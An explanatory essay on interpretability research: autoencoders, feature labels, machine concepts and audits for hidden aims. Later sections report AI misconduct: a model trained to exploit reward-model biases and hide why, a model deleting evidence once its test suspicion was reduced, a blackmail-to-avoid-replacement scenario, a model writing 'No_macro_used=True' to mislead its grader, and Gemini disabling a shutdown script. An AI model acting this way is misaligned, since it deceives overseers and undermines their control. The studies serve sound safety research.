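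The models may also not be far enough ahead of people to test premise 3 properly, since it is about models that outstrip people by much more. Aaronson thinks humans would very likely have proved his conjecture with some more years of work. If so, the AI reached an idea within the experts' range faster than they did, and it isn't surprising that they could follow it. The autumn's proofs do count against a stronger claim that people sometimes make, that a model's ideas will become incomprehensible as soon as it outperforms the experts.

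### The proof is not the search

A mathematician who fully understands one of these proofs may know very little about how the model found it. Human authors also leave out their false starts and often replace their first argument with a neater one. But a reader can ask them how they found the proof, and they can usually remember some of it.

Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the ETH algorithm on 16 October, without human input, after producing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Researchers and Claude then worked on the presentation. The resulting paper justifies each step of the algorithm, but it doesn't record what made the model try that step or what it had tried before.

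The ten million words would be more informative, but they also wouldn't be enough to establish which concepts the model used. The model chose each word through a calculation in its activations, and it could have used a concept there that it never wrote down. For example, it might have had some measure of how promising an approach was, much as a chess master has a feeling for a position. Such a concept would guide much of the search without appearing in the proof, because a proof only has to be correct.

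The simpler proofs are even further from the model's own reasoning. Mazor and Pass understand why ETH is false through an argument whose main ideas are their own. This is at least as good for a computer scientist as understanding Anthropic's argument, but it doesn't show how Claude thinks, just as the seven readable observables match a jet-tagging network without copying its calculation.

Mathematics also suits human readers unusually well because, to convince anyone, the model must break its argument into steps and define every new term using old ones. The Riemann library, for instance, builds directly only on Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions people wrote or checked. However strange a concept was inside the model, its written version has to connect to concepts that mathematicians already have. A model that is writing a business plan or deciding what to tell a user doesn't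 have to explain its concepts this way, so they can affect what it does without ever being put into words.

Researchers could test whether a model's written definition corresponds to something it used to find the proof. They could take a new idea from one of these proofs, such as the code for unique games, and look for a matching direction in the model's activations during the search. If the direction was active long before the model first described the code, and deleting it made the model less likely to find the proof, the definition would probably correspond to something the model used. If they found no such direction, the definition might be a translation of something else, written for the reader.

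## Features in language models that have no human name

To find out whether a model used a strange idea before writing it down, researchers need to find directions that nobody has named. Probes can't do this, so they usually use a sparse autoencoder, which is based on the assumption that an activation is the sum of a few directions from a long list.

Let $x$ be the activation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The autoencoder has a much longer list of learned directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, each of length 1. For every activation it calculates an amount $f_i \ge 0$ of each direction and adds them up to rebuild the activation:

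$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for calculating the amounts, to make the following as small as possible on average:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the price. (Many newer versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of directions per activation.)

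Suppose activations have just two numbers, and the directions are (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for legal text and (0.6, 0.8) for French legal text. The activation (3, 4) equals 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, or simply 5 of the third. Both rebuild it perfectly. But if $\lambda = 0.1$, using two directions costs 0.7 and using one costs 0.5, so the autoencoder will favour "French legal text". (Using 4.95 instead of 5 is cheaper still, at 0.4975, so the penalty also makes the rebuilt activation slightly too small.)

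The autoencoder gave "French legal text" its own feature because using one feature incurred a smaller penalty than using several. This doesn't show that the model treats French legal text as a single concept. How finely an autoencoder divides concepts depends partly on the size of the penalty and the number of features available, and researchers choose both.

### Labels written by a model

According to *DECODE* (2026), a typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 candidate features. Labelling 262,144 features at one minute each would take a person more than two working years, so researchers have language models write the labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest stage of the process and the stage where the process becomes less reliable.

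*C2R* (2026) uses a typical procedure. One model takes 15 passages and the candidate feature's activity in them, and writes a short description of the feature. A second model uses the description to predict whether the feature will be active in 15 new passages. In a check, the second model's judgements matched those of human readers 97.3% of the time.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores labels on four passages where the feature is active and four where it isn't. If $r^+$ is the share of active passages that the label fits, and $r^-$ is the share of inactive ones that it correctly excludes, the score is

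$$\frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

A label that fits everything, such as "English text", has $r^+ = 1$ and $r^- = 0$, so it scores zero. A label that fits three of the four active passages and excludes all the inactive ones scores 0.86. These scores measure only recognition, one of the four tests of grasp, so a label can get a perfect score without describing what the model uses the feature for.

Some features are easy to label. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) gives the examples of the word "you", the ending "-ly", and "the" when it follows "and". Other features are active on a jumble of words that no description predicts. The share of features in each group depends on how high a description must score to pass, and the scores themselves can be misleading.

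*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Models that used the labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, where guessing would give 0.5. However, whoever built the tests had cut each active passage so that the feature's strongest point was always the ninth of 17 tokens (words or parts of words), and a rule that used only the position of the marked tokens reached 0.969. The study shows that a high score may have little to do with the label, though it doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the labelling and scoring procedure. A figure for the share of well-labelled features therefore means little without the details of how researchers measured it.

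### The activity that labels don't cover

Even perfect labels would describe only the part of an activation that the autoencoder rebuilds. In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million candidate features on its Claude 3 Sonnet model. These autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in activations unexplained. The same year, OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million candidate features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

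A newer method replaces the list of directions with ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a description of up to 500 tokens, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations explained 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

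At least some of the other 20% to 40% could probably be put into words with longer descriptions or more training, since the descriptions had a length limit and the reconstructions were still improving as training continued.

The 60% to 80% figure could also overstate how much English captures if the two copies had developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The second copy then did only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Many details in the descriptions are still false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The researchers therefore trust broad themes more, especially ones that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

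Descriptions of a model's activations can reveal information that the model doesn't report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had Qwen3-8B judge attributes such as the native language of a person who had written an essay in English. For almost all 32 ways of asking, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the essay itself.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines how much of a model's activity the model is ready to put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in the model's activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to use that token, immediately or later. Most of the model's features lie outside the part of its activity that these directions describe. When the researchers suppressed that part, the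 model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic adds that models don't need it to recall simple facts.

This is mildly encouraging for overseers, because the reasoning they worry about seems to depend on concepts that have words. However, the method looks only for directions that correspond to words, so it could easily miss a concept without one. The activity outside this part may also involve concepts that people have names for. For example, a model may track a word's part of speech or the length of a line without being able to report it.

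### Why a feature might have no label

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that many features don't fit human categories, and leaves open whether people could understand them in principle. An unlabelled feature has several possible explanations, which predict different results.

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| The method is at fault | The direction disappears when they retrain the autoencoder, or deleting it makes no difference to the model |
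| It is a human concept that nobody has recognised yet | A specialist can name it, and the name predicts when it is active |
| It is a machine-only concept that people can learn | No existing name fits, but people who study examples can apply it to new cases |
| It is an alien concept | It affects the model's behaviour, but no way of teaching it to people works |

Researchers should first rule out faults in the method, which are common. *DECODE* describes pairs of features that each respond to an arbitrary selection of mathematical terms, with no difference between them for anyone to name. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can work well even if its features aren't reproducible. Pierucci and colleagues also cite experiments in which autoencoder features matched something recognisable in the text, and so could be given a good label, but had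 little effect on the model's calculations.

The Base64 feature from Bricken's team was a human concept that most of the team didn't recognise. Showing unlabelled features to more specialists would probably reveal other such concepts. For concepts that only machines have, researchers could adapt the experiment with chess grandmasters, but nobody seems to have done this on any scale with a language model's unlabelled features.

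Pierucci and colleagues suggest searching for alien concepts by looking for structures that researchers can find repeatedly and that affect the model's behaviour, but that different methods label differently. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end but doesn't, and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. A person might call all three "an expectation that turns out to be wrong", which could be close to the model's concept without matching it.

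Researchers could measure how closely a human label matches a feature by replacing the feature's real activity with the activity the label predicts. If the model performed almost as well, the label would have captured nearly everything that matters about the feature. If it performed much worse, the label would have missed something, but that alone wouldn't show that people can't learn what it missed.

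### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for what models have learned. They assume that a model's concepts differ from human ones, even where the two seem to match. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment<sub>M</sub>" (M for machine), as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has found yet.

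New words also save effort. People could describe a house every time instead of using the word "house", but conversation would be slow, and they couldn't form compounds such as "houseboat".

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to express anything if the description is long enough, but argue that such descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. Their argument is therefore about a limit in practice, although the paper's title sounds like a claim about a limit in principle. They also accept that naming a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and suggest choosing concepts just beyond what the learner already knows.

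In one early experiment, researchers taught Google's model Gemma a new word for answers that Gemma rates highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and said the answer should be "extremely" the new word, Gemma wrote an effusive recipe. When they said "extremely not", it refused on safety grounds. On average, Gemma rated the "extremely" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not" answers 3.2. The researchers learned something about which answers Gemma rates lower, but it was not hard to understand.

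Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the approach more thoroughly on a small version of Gemma. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word for a concept, say "zib", with its own list. They then prepared 2,100 training examples, each with a question that ends in a request for a zib answer, a reply that shows the concept and an ordinary reply. Training adjusted only the numbers for "zib" until the model favoured the replies that show the concept.

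Next, they ask the model what the word means, either by requesting synonyms or by asking 12 open questions and having another model condense the answers into a description. The model has never seen a definition of the word, so it could be making up its answers. To check, the researchers replace the new word with the description or synonym and see whether the model behaves the same. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

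| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, but a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description. The description for wrong answers is an instruction to avoid coherent explanations and often to reply with a random word or string of characters. Those replies are certainly wrong, which explains the high score, but the description leaves out fluent, confident mistakes.

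The best-known result came from an informal experiment with single-sentence answers, in which Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the new word. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that "lack" also reproduced the new word's curt tone, which an explicit request for a single sentence did not. The choice of word is strange, but people can easily understand the concept, and "curt" already describes the tone.

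Since the researchers chose nearly all of these concepts themselves, the experiments mostly test whether a model can describe what people already understand. The closest they came to a machine's own concept was an answer to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigns a higher probability than to the usual answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given a new word and 28% of the time when given only a few examples. The word evidently works as an instruction, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone could explain what these answers have in common. In the other experiments, too, models had to use the descriptions, but people should do this if the aim is human understanding.

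A model may be unusually well placed to describe those of its own features that have no human name. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that a model generally learns to explain its own features better than a different model does, even if the other model is considerably more capable. But they used explanations from existing interpretability methods as the correct answers, so the result is weaker evidence about features that those methods don't label well.

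### Do capable systems arrive at the same concepts?

People would need fewer new words if capable systems tended to develop the concepts people already have. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts something like this. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarize almost everything about them that matters from a distance. Any system that needs to predict the world efficiently should therefore discover much the same quantities.

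Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It predicts that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if one network learned from images and the other from text, because both are modelling the same reality.

Researchers can test whether an image model and a language model organise the world similarly by giving 1,000 pictures to the first and the matching captions to the second. They then use each model's activations to find each item's ten nearest neighbours. If the models are similar, a picture of a ferry and its caption should have many of the same neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of them by chance.

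Global measures instead compare the arrangement of all the items. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that these measures make large models look alike for reasons unrelated to concepts. Unrelated activations look more similar if they have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a lucky match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

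To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that they no longer matched, recalculated the scores, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced. The global convergence largely disappeared. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

Other researchers dispute what this means. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction for picking the best pair of layers can itself remove the trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) says that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the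 models are converging to.

That disagreement matters more for interpretability than the one about measurement, and several signs suggest that what models have in common may not be human concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike (0.864 on a global measure of similarity) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score can come from a shared design. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

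*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models. Three grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that look different. This suggests that the models share statistics about which words occur together more than they share meanings.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that 21 language models and people associate with abstract concepts. The models produced more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They also agreed with one another much more than with people. Pierucci and colleagues point out that independent models could converge on a distinction that has no adequate human description.

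Two different concepts can also be about equally useful for the same task. In the jet-tagging study by Faucett and colleagues, an unfamiliar formula worked about as well as a simple count of particles. A system could have learned either one, but only the count would match a concept physicists already had.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines outperform people, because people don't yet know how to do what those machines do. But that doesn't show that people can't learn. One of their examples is AlphaGo's move 37. They say the concept behind it is not yet understood, but Go professionals now play such moves themselves.

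Most of this evidence comes from models that learned from human writing or from pictures that people took and captioned. If those models share concepts with people, the cause may be the data rather than the structure of the world. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so the human chess concepts found in it are better evidence for natural abstractions, but chess is a small domain with fixed rules.

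### Are larger models harder to read?

Olah guessed that models become easier to interpret as they approach human level and harder once they pass it. An early test, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), had people study images that strongly activate one unit of a network, then choose which of two new images would also activate it. Across nine networks, neither a larger model nor more training data made the task easier, and the newest networks seemed harder to interpret than older ones. This counts against the first half of Olah's guess, at least in vision. It provides little evidence about the second half, because these networks were not far better than people at understanding images.

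The evidence from language models is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' English descriptions explained less of the variation in Claude Opus 4.6 than in two smaller models from Anthropic's Haiku line, which fits the idea that stronger models are harder to describe. But the Opus descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions revealed information the researchers knew was there. The three models had different amounts of training for this method, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison of size.

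Developers can also try to make models readable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) added a module of concepts to language models and trained them across a thousandfold range of computing power. All four measures of interpretability improved with scale, and the module only slightly affected how quickly the models' performance improved. These results concern a component designed to be readable, so the models might still use unfamiliar concepts elsewhere.

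A direct test of the fall in readability would need models from the same family, some below the level of human experts at a task such as mathematics and some well above it. Researchers would have to use the same kind of autoencoder and the same labelling model throughout, since a better labeller could hide a real decline. They would also need to measure how much of each model's performance depends on features without a good label. Counting those features wouldn't be enough, because a million of them might hardly affect the model's answers to users, while a single one could determine them.

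## Finding a model's hidden aims without understanding all of it

Nobody can study every feature of a large model, so it matters whether some human must understand the concepts that determine the model's behavior (premise 4). A company deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know whether it has a hidden aim, and people might be able to find that out with a few concepts they already have.

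### Four teams and a planted aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find an aim deliberately hidden in a language model. The researchers based the aim on a weakness in how companies train chatbots. Developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores a chatbot's answers in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting them instead of helping the user.

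The researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study in which all reward models shared 52 biases. Some of the biases are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt someone, such as a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. The model also acted on biases they had left out of this training, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

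Four teams who knew nothing about this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded, one in about 90 minutes. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

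The fourth team lacked both the parameters and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on the training data. Auditors can use an autoencoder like a search engine, to get from a strange answer to the documents that explain it. This helps only if such documents exist and the auditors have them.

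In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents in place of people. Agents that could read English descriptions of the model's activations could find the hidden aim without access to any training data. Typically, an agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found the chocolate described as a known bias of reward models. An autoencoder trained on the same general text didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

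The descriptions came from a copy of the model under investigation, so the describer had also learned about the invented study. The descriptions mentioned reward models when the activations came from just before the middle of the network, but not when they came from two thirds of the way through. Agents that had only the first-stage training data did better than agents that had all of it, because those with all the data assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there.

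The successful teams didn't need to understand most of the model, such as how it composes a recipe. They needed only one idea that people already had, that the model was exploiting errors in its scoring. This counts against premise 4 as a general rule. But the researchers had taught the model its aim through English documents, so the aim had to be one people could describe. The model was also far less capable than the experts who audited it.

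Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 that audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that sabotaged its work subtly would be a harder test.

### A model that suspects a test

Auditors of a real model don't know whether it has hidden aims. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), for example, describes 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong. The model never did, but over 80% of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

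The researchers tried to reduce the suspicion inside the model. They chose 14 directions in its activations that seemed related to being tested. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. For example, they took the activation at the end of a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and subtracted the activation at the end of a similar sentence about an AI having a conversation. They then pushed the model's activations away from these directions, one at a time, while it worked.

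| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaves normally | Misbehaves with suspicion reduced | Older Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In the tempting scenarios, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some made it misbehave. Pushing the model away from ten random features with the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour probably didn't come just from disturbing the model.

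In one scenario, the model works for a company and has been giving students its employer's techniques. A maintenance period gives it a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. Normally it refuses to do so and doesn't mention a test. When researchers reduce its suspicion that it is being tested, it does its routine work and then deletes the files. This suggests that an unstated suspicion affected its original answer. But the altered model didn't discuss whether to delete the files, which is unusual, so the researchers may simply have impaired its reasoning.

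Anthropic's researchers only partly understood the model's suspicion. The four features that had grown most relevant during training only weakly distinguished good from bad behaviour. The researchers couldn't predict which directions would change the model's behaviour or explain the mechanism. The suspicion might involve strategic deception, or it might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

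Even so, the researchers learned that the perfect score on their tests was partly due to the model's suspicion, which matters to anyone relying on that score. They didn't learn how often the model would misbehave in real use. The 8–9% figure was the highest from 14 directions, at strengths they had adjusted to make the effects as visible as possible.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used English descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations to look for similar suspicion. They found signs of it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 sets of tests. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer called Kyle to avoid being replaced. It declined without saying it suspected anything, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

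Nobody can check such a description directly against what the model believes, so the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, which should make the model less suspicious. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same. The method misses some cases. In the blackmail test, it detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

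Anthropic's later audit of Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Catching a physicist in a lie

These audits support an argument that people could recognise deception or an unwanted aim even in a model whose knowledge they couldn't understand. For example, if a physicist tells her funders that a detector has met its noise target but writes in her notebook that it has missed, someone who reads both can catch the lie without knowing what causes the noise.

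In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for a task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts for repeated commands. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. In descriptions of its activations, the line appears as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, so a reader can see the problem without understanding the script.

To hide something, a model also has to keep track of what its overseers believe and what they would object to. These are everyday concepts about people, the kind DelRivo expects to stay readable.

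In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, the 2024 podcast episode that discussed the Base64 features, Patel doubted both that people could understand the bad outcome and that researchers could reliably detect deception. A model might have backup mechanisms for deception that researchers miss, or researchers might label a mechanism wrongly, especially if they can't understand what the model produces.

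Bricken replied that researchers can switch off any part of a model and see what changes, and that AI systems can do much of the labelling. He thought a coarser description should make sense, and supported this with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that a player who makes a superhuman chess move should be able to distil it into reasons. Patel wasn't sure that such a description always exists.

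Chess endgame databases give some support to Patel's doubt because they contain winning moves that nobody has found a short explanation for. But a description of a plan can often be useful to an overseer even if it doesn't explain why the plan works. An overseer who learned that a model was trying to stop the user from checking the accounts would know enough to intervene, even if the accounting were incomprehensible.

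Bricken also suggested a way to search for dangerous concepts. A small autoencoder might have one feature for biology, where a much larger one has separate features for cells, diseases and eventually anthrax. The finer features tend to point in roughly the same direction as the coarse one, so researchers could save compute by monitoring the biology feature and looking at the finer ones only when it becomes active. Patel objected that a model might not organise its concepts as people do, so a dangerous concept could belong to a group that seems to be about shoes, where nobody would look for it.

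A more serious objection is that judging whether an act is harmful may require a concept the overseer lacks. The physicist could mislead her funders by telling them only true things and leaving out that the mirrors warp at full power. To see that she had left out something important, they would need to know why warped mirrors matter. She could also be honest and wrong. Similarly, a model might recommend a change to a power grid that causes a blackout through a mechanism nobody else could have followed. If the model hadn't foreseen the blackout either, auditors looking for deception would find none.

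The aim itself might also be hard to recognise. A model trained to be helpful could learn a slightly different concept, "helpful<sub>M</sub>" in Hewitt's notation, which matches the human concept in every test but differs from it in some unusual situation. Auditors who found the feature for this concept would probably label it "helpfulness" and be reassured.

The argument therefore works best for models that represent their own conduct as something to hide. Such models account for much of what worries safety researchers, but overseers also need to catch honest mistakes and slightly wrong aims. To catch those, they may need someone to explain the concepts they don't understand.

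### Help from another model

The explainer could be an AI, like the assistants that help Hubinger's "amplified" overseer. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose something similar in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, except that the model being studied does the teaching. It talks with a person, estimates what the person already understands and adapts its explanations. The researchers accept that this depends on a cooperative model and is less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where the model may be deceptive.

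In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why it is hard to train even an honest explainer. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. People watch the vault through a camera and want to know whether the diamond is still there. This question uses only human concepts, even if the AI also uses other concepts to understand how a thief might steal the diamond.

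They could train a "reporter" that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions about the vault. During training, people reward it for correct answers in cases where they know the truth. But two very different reporters would do equally well:

- One translates what the AI has worked out about the diamond.
- The other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe.

If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the other reporter answers that it is still there. Training can't separate the two reporters unless it includes cases like this with the correct answer, which people can't supply when the trick fools them.

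This problem would get worse the less the AI's concepts resembled human ones, because honest translation would become more complicated while predicting human opinion might stay about as easy. Training could then favour the reporter that gives people the answers they expect. Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the reporter that translates honestly, and found a way each could fail.

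Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because it rewards descriptions for helping a second network rebuild activations, not for agreeing with people. The describer might therefore reveal something the model itself would lie about, though it gets many details wrong. The researchers think that with much longer training, the two networks would probably develop a code that people can't read.

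Another approach is to train a model to answer direct questions about activations, as Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* does. This helps an auditor who has a specific worry, but a question can suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such models, rewording a question could change the models' scores by about ten percentage points. One model, asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, invented a reason about memorable brand names.

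### Checking a simplified explanation

A person who can't follow a model's calculation can't check a simplified explanation against it, but she can test what the explanation predicts. One such experiment requires no knowledge of activations to follow. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number and shown a formula that rewarded even numbers. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though descriptions of its activations did. The researchers edited these descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, turned the edited text back into activations, and applied the difference to the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change.

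Such tests don't always give a clear result. When the researchers tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the same way, they succeeded only about half the time.

A second method can help correct a misleading label. In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The second method, which traces how features affect an answer, confirmed that the model had already worked out 491 and relied more on that than on the tool. An overseer who saw only the word "deception" would probably have misjudged this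 case.

Explanations also need a control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall that in 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Many interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which haven't learned anything. If an AI assistant explains such a network as convincingly as it explains a trained one, people have little reason to believe either explanation.

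A listener could also test the assistant on a mix of ordinary models and models with planted aims, like the one that Marks and colleagues made. She wouldn't have to follow its reasoning, only count how often its verdicts were right. But people can plant only aims they can think of, so an assistant might pass every such test and still fail on an aim that nobody could have described, just as the wrong reporter gives correct answers until someone fakes what the camera shows.

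Omissions are the hardest thing to check for, because an explanation can leave out the part that matters even when every sentence in it is true. Researchers can measure how much of an activation a description fails to recover, but they can't tell from this whether the missing part is a detail of grammar or a reason to distrust the model.

### Two research teams change course

The people who build these tools have become less ambitious about understanding models completely. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because it was disappointed with its progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). It would instead work on specific safety problems and judge its methods by whether they solve measurable tasks, such as finding a planted aim.

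The obstacles researchers list to explaining a network completely are mostly technical. Networks seem to store many concepts in overlapping patterns of neurons, and autoencoders still reconstruct activations with large errors. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Models that work through long tasks are harder still to explain, and models designed to be readable are too expensive at the largest scale. These obstacles prevent researchers from getting a complete explanation, so they aren't evidence about whether people could understand one.

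Nanda and colleagues also argue that complete understanding often isn't necessary. They cite the work on Sonnet 4.5, where they say "partial understanding sufficed". They go too far in saying that the tests measured the model's suspicion and not its alignment. Anthropic found that the model's behaviour had also improved for reasons other than suspicion, and that even with its suspicion reduced, the model misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4.

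Their own investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better example of how little understanding may be needed. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, without looking inside the model, and this suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown always came first, it complied every time.

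This method depends on the model writing down its reasoning in words that people can follow. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. The team now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may be doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know why.

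These reasons concern the urgency of the work and the loss of an easy source of evidence. They don't suggest that Anthropic's researchers found an explanation they couldn't understand. But researchers can't tell that an explanation is too hard for people until they have it, and current tools usually fail to produce one.

That could change if the technical obstacles are smaller than most researchers think. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the evidence for overlapping concepts. He found that after ordinary improvements to the design of InceptionV1, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He says people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers could take a model that outperforms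 experts at some task and test directly whether those experts can understand how it does so.
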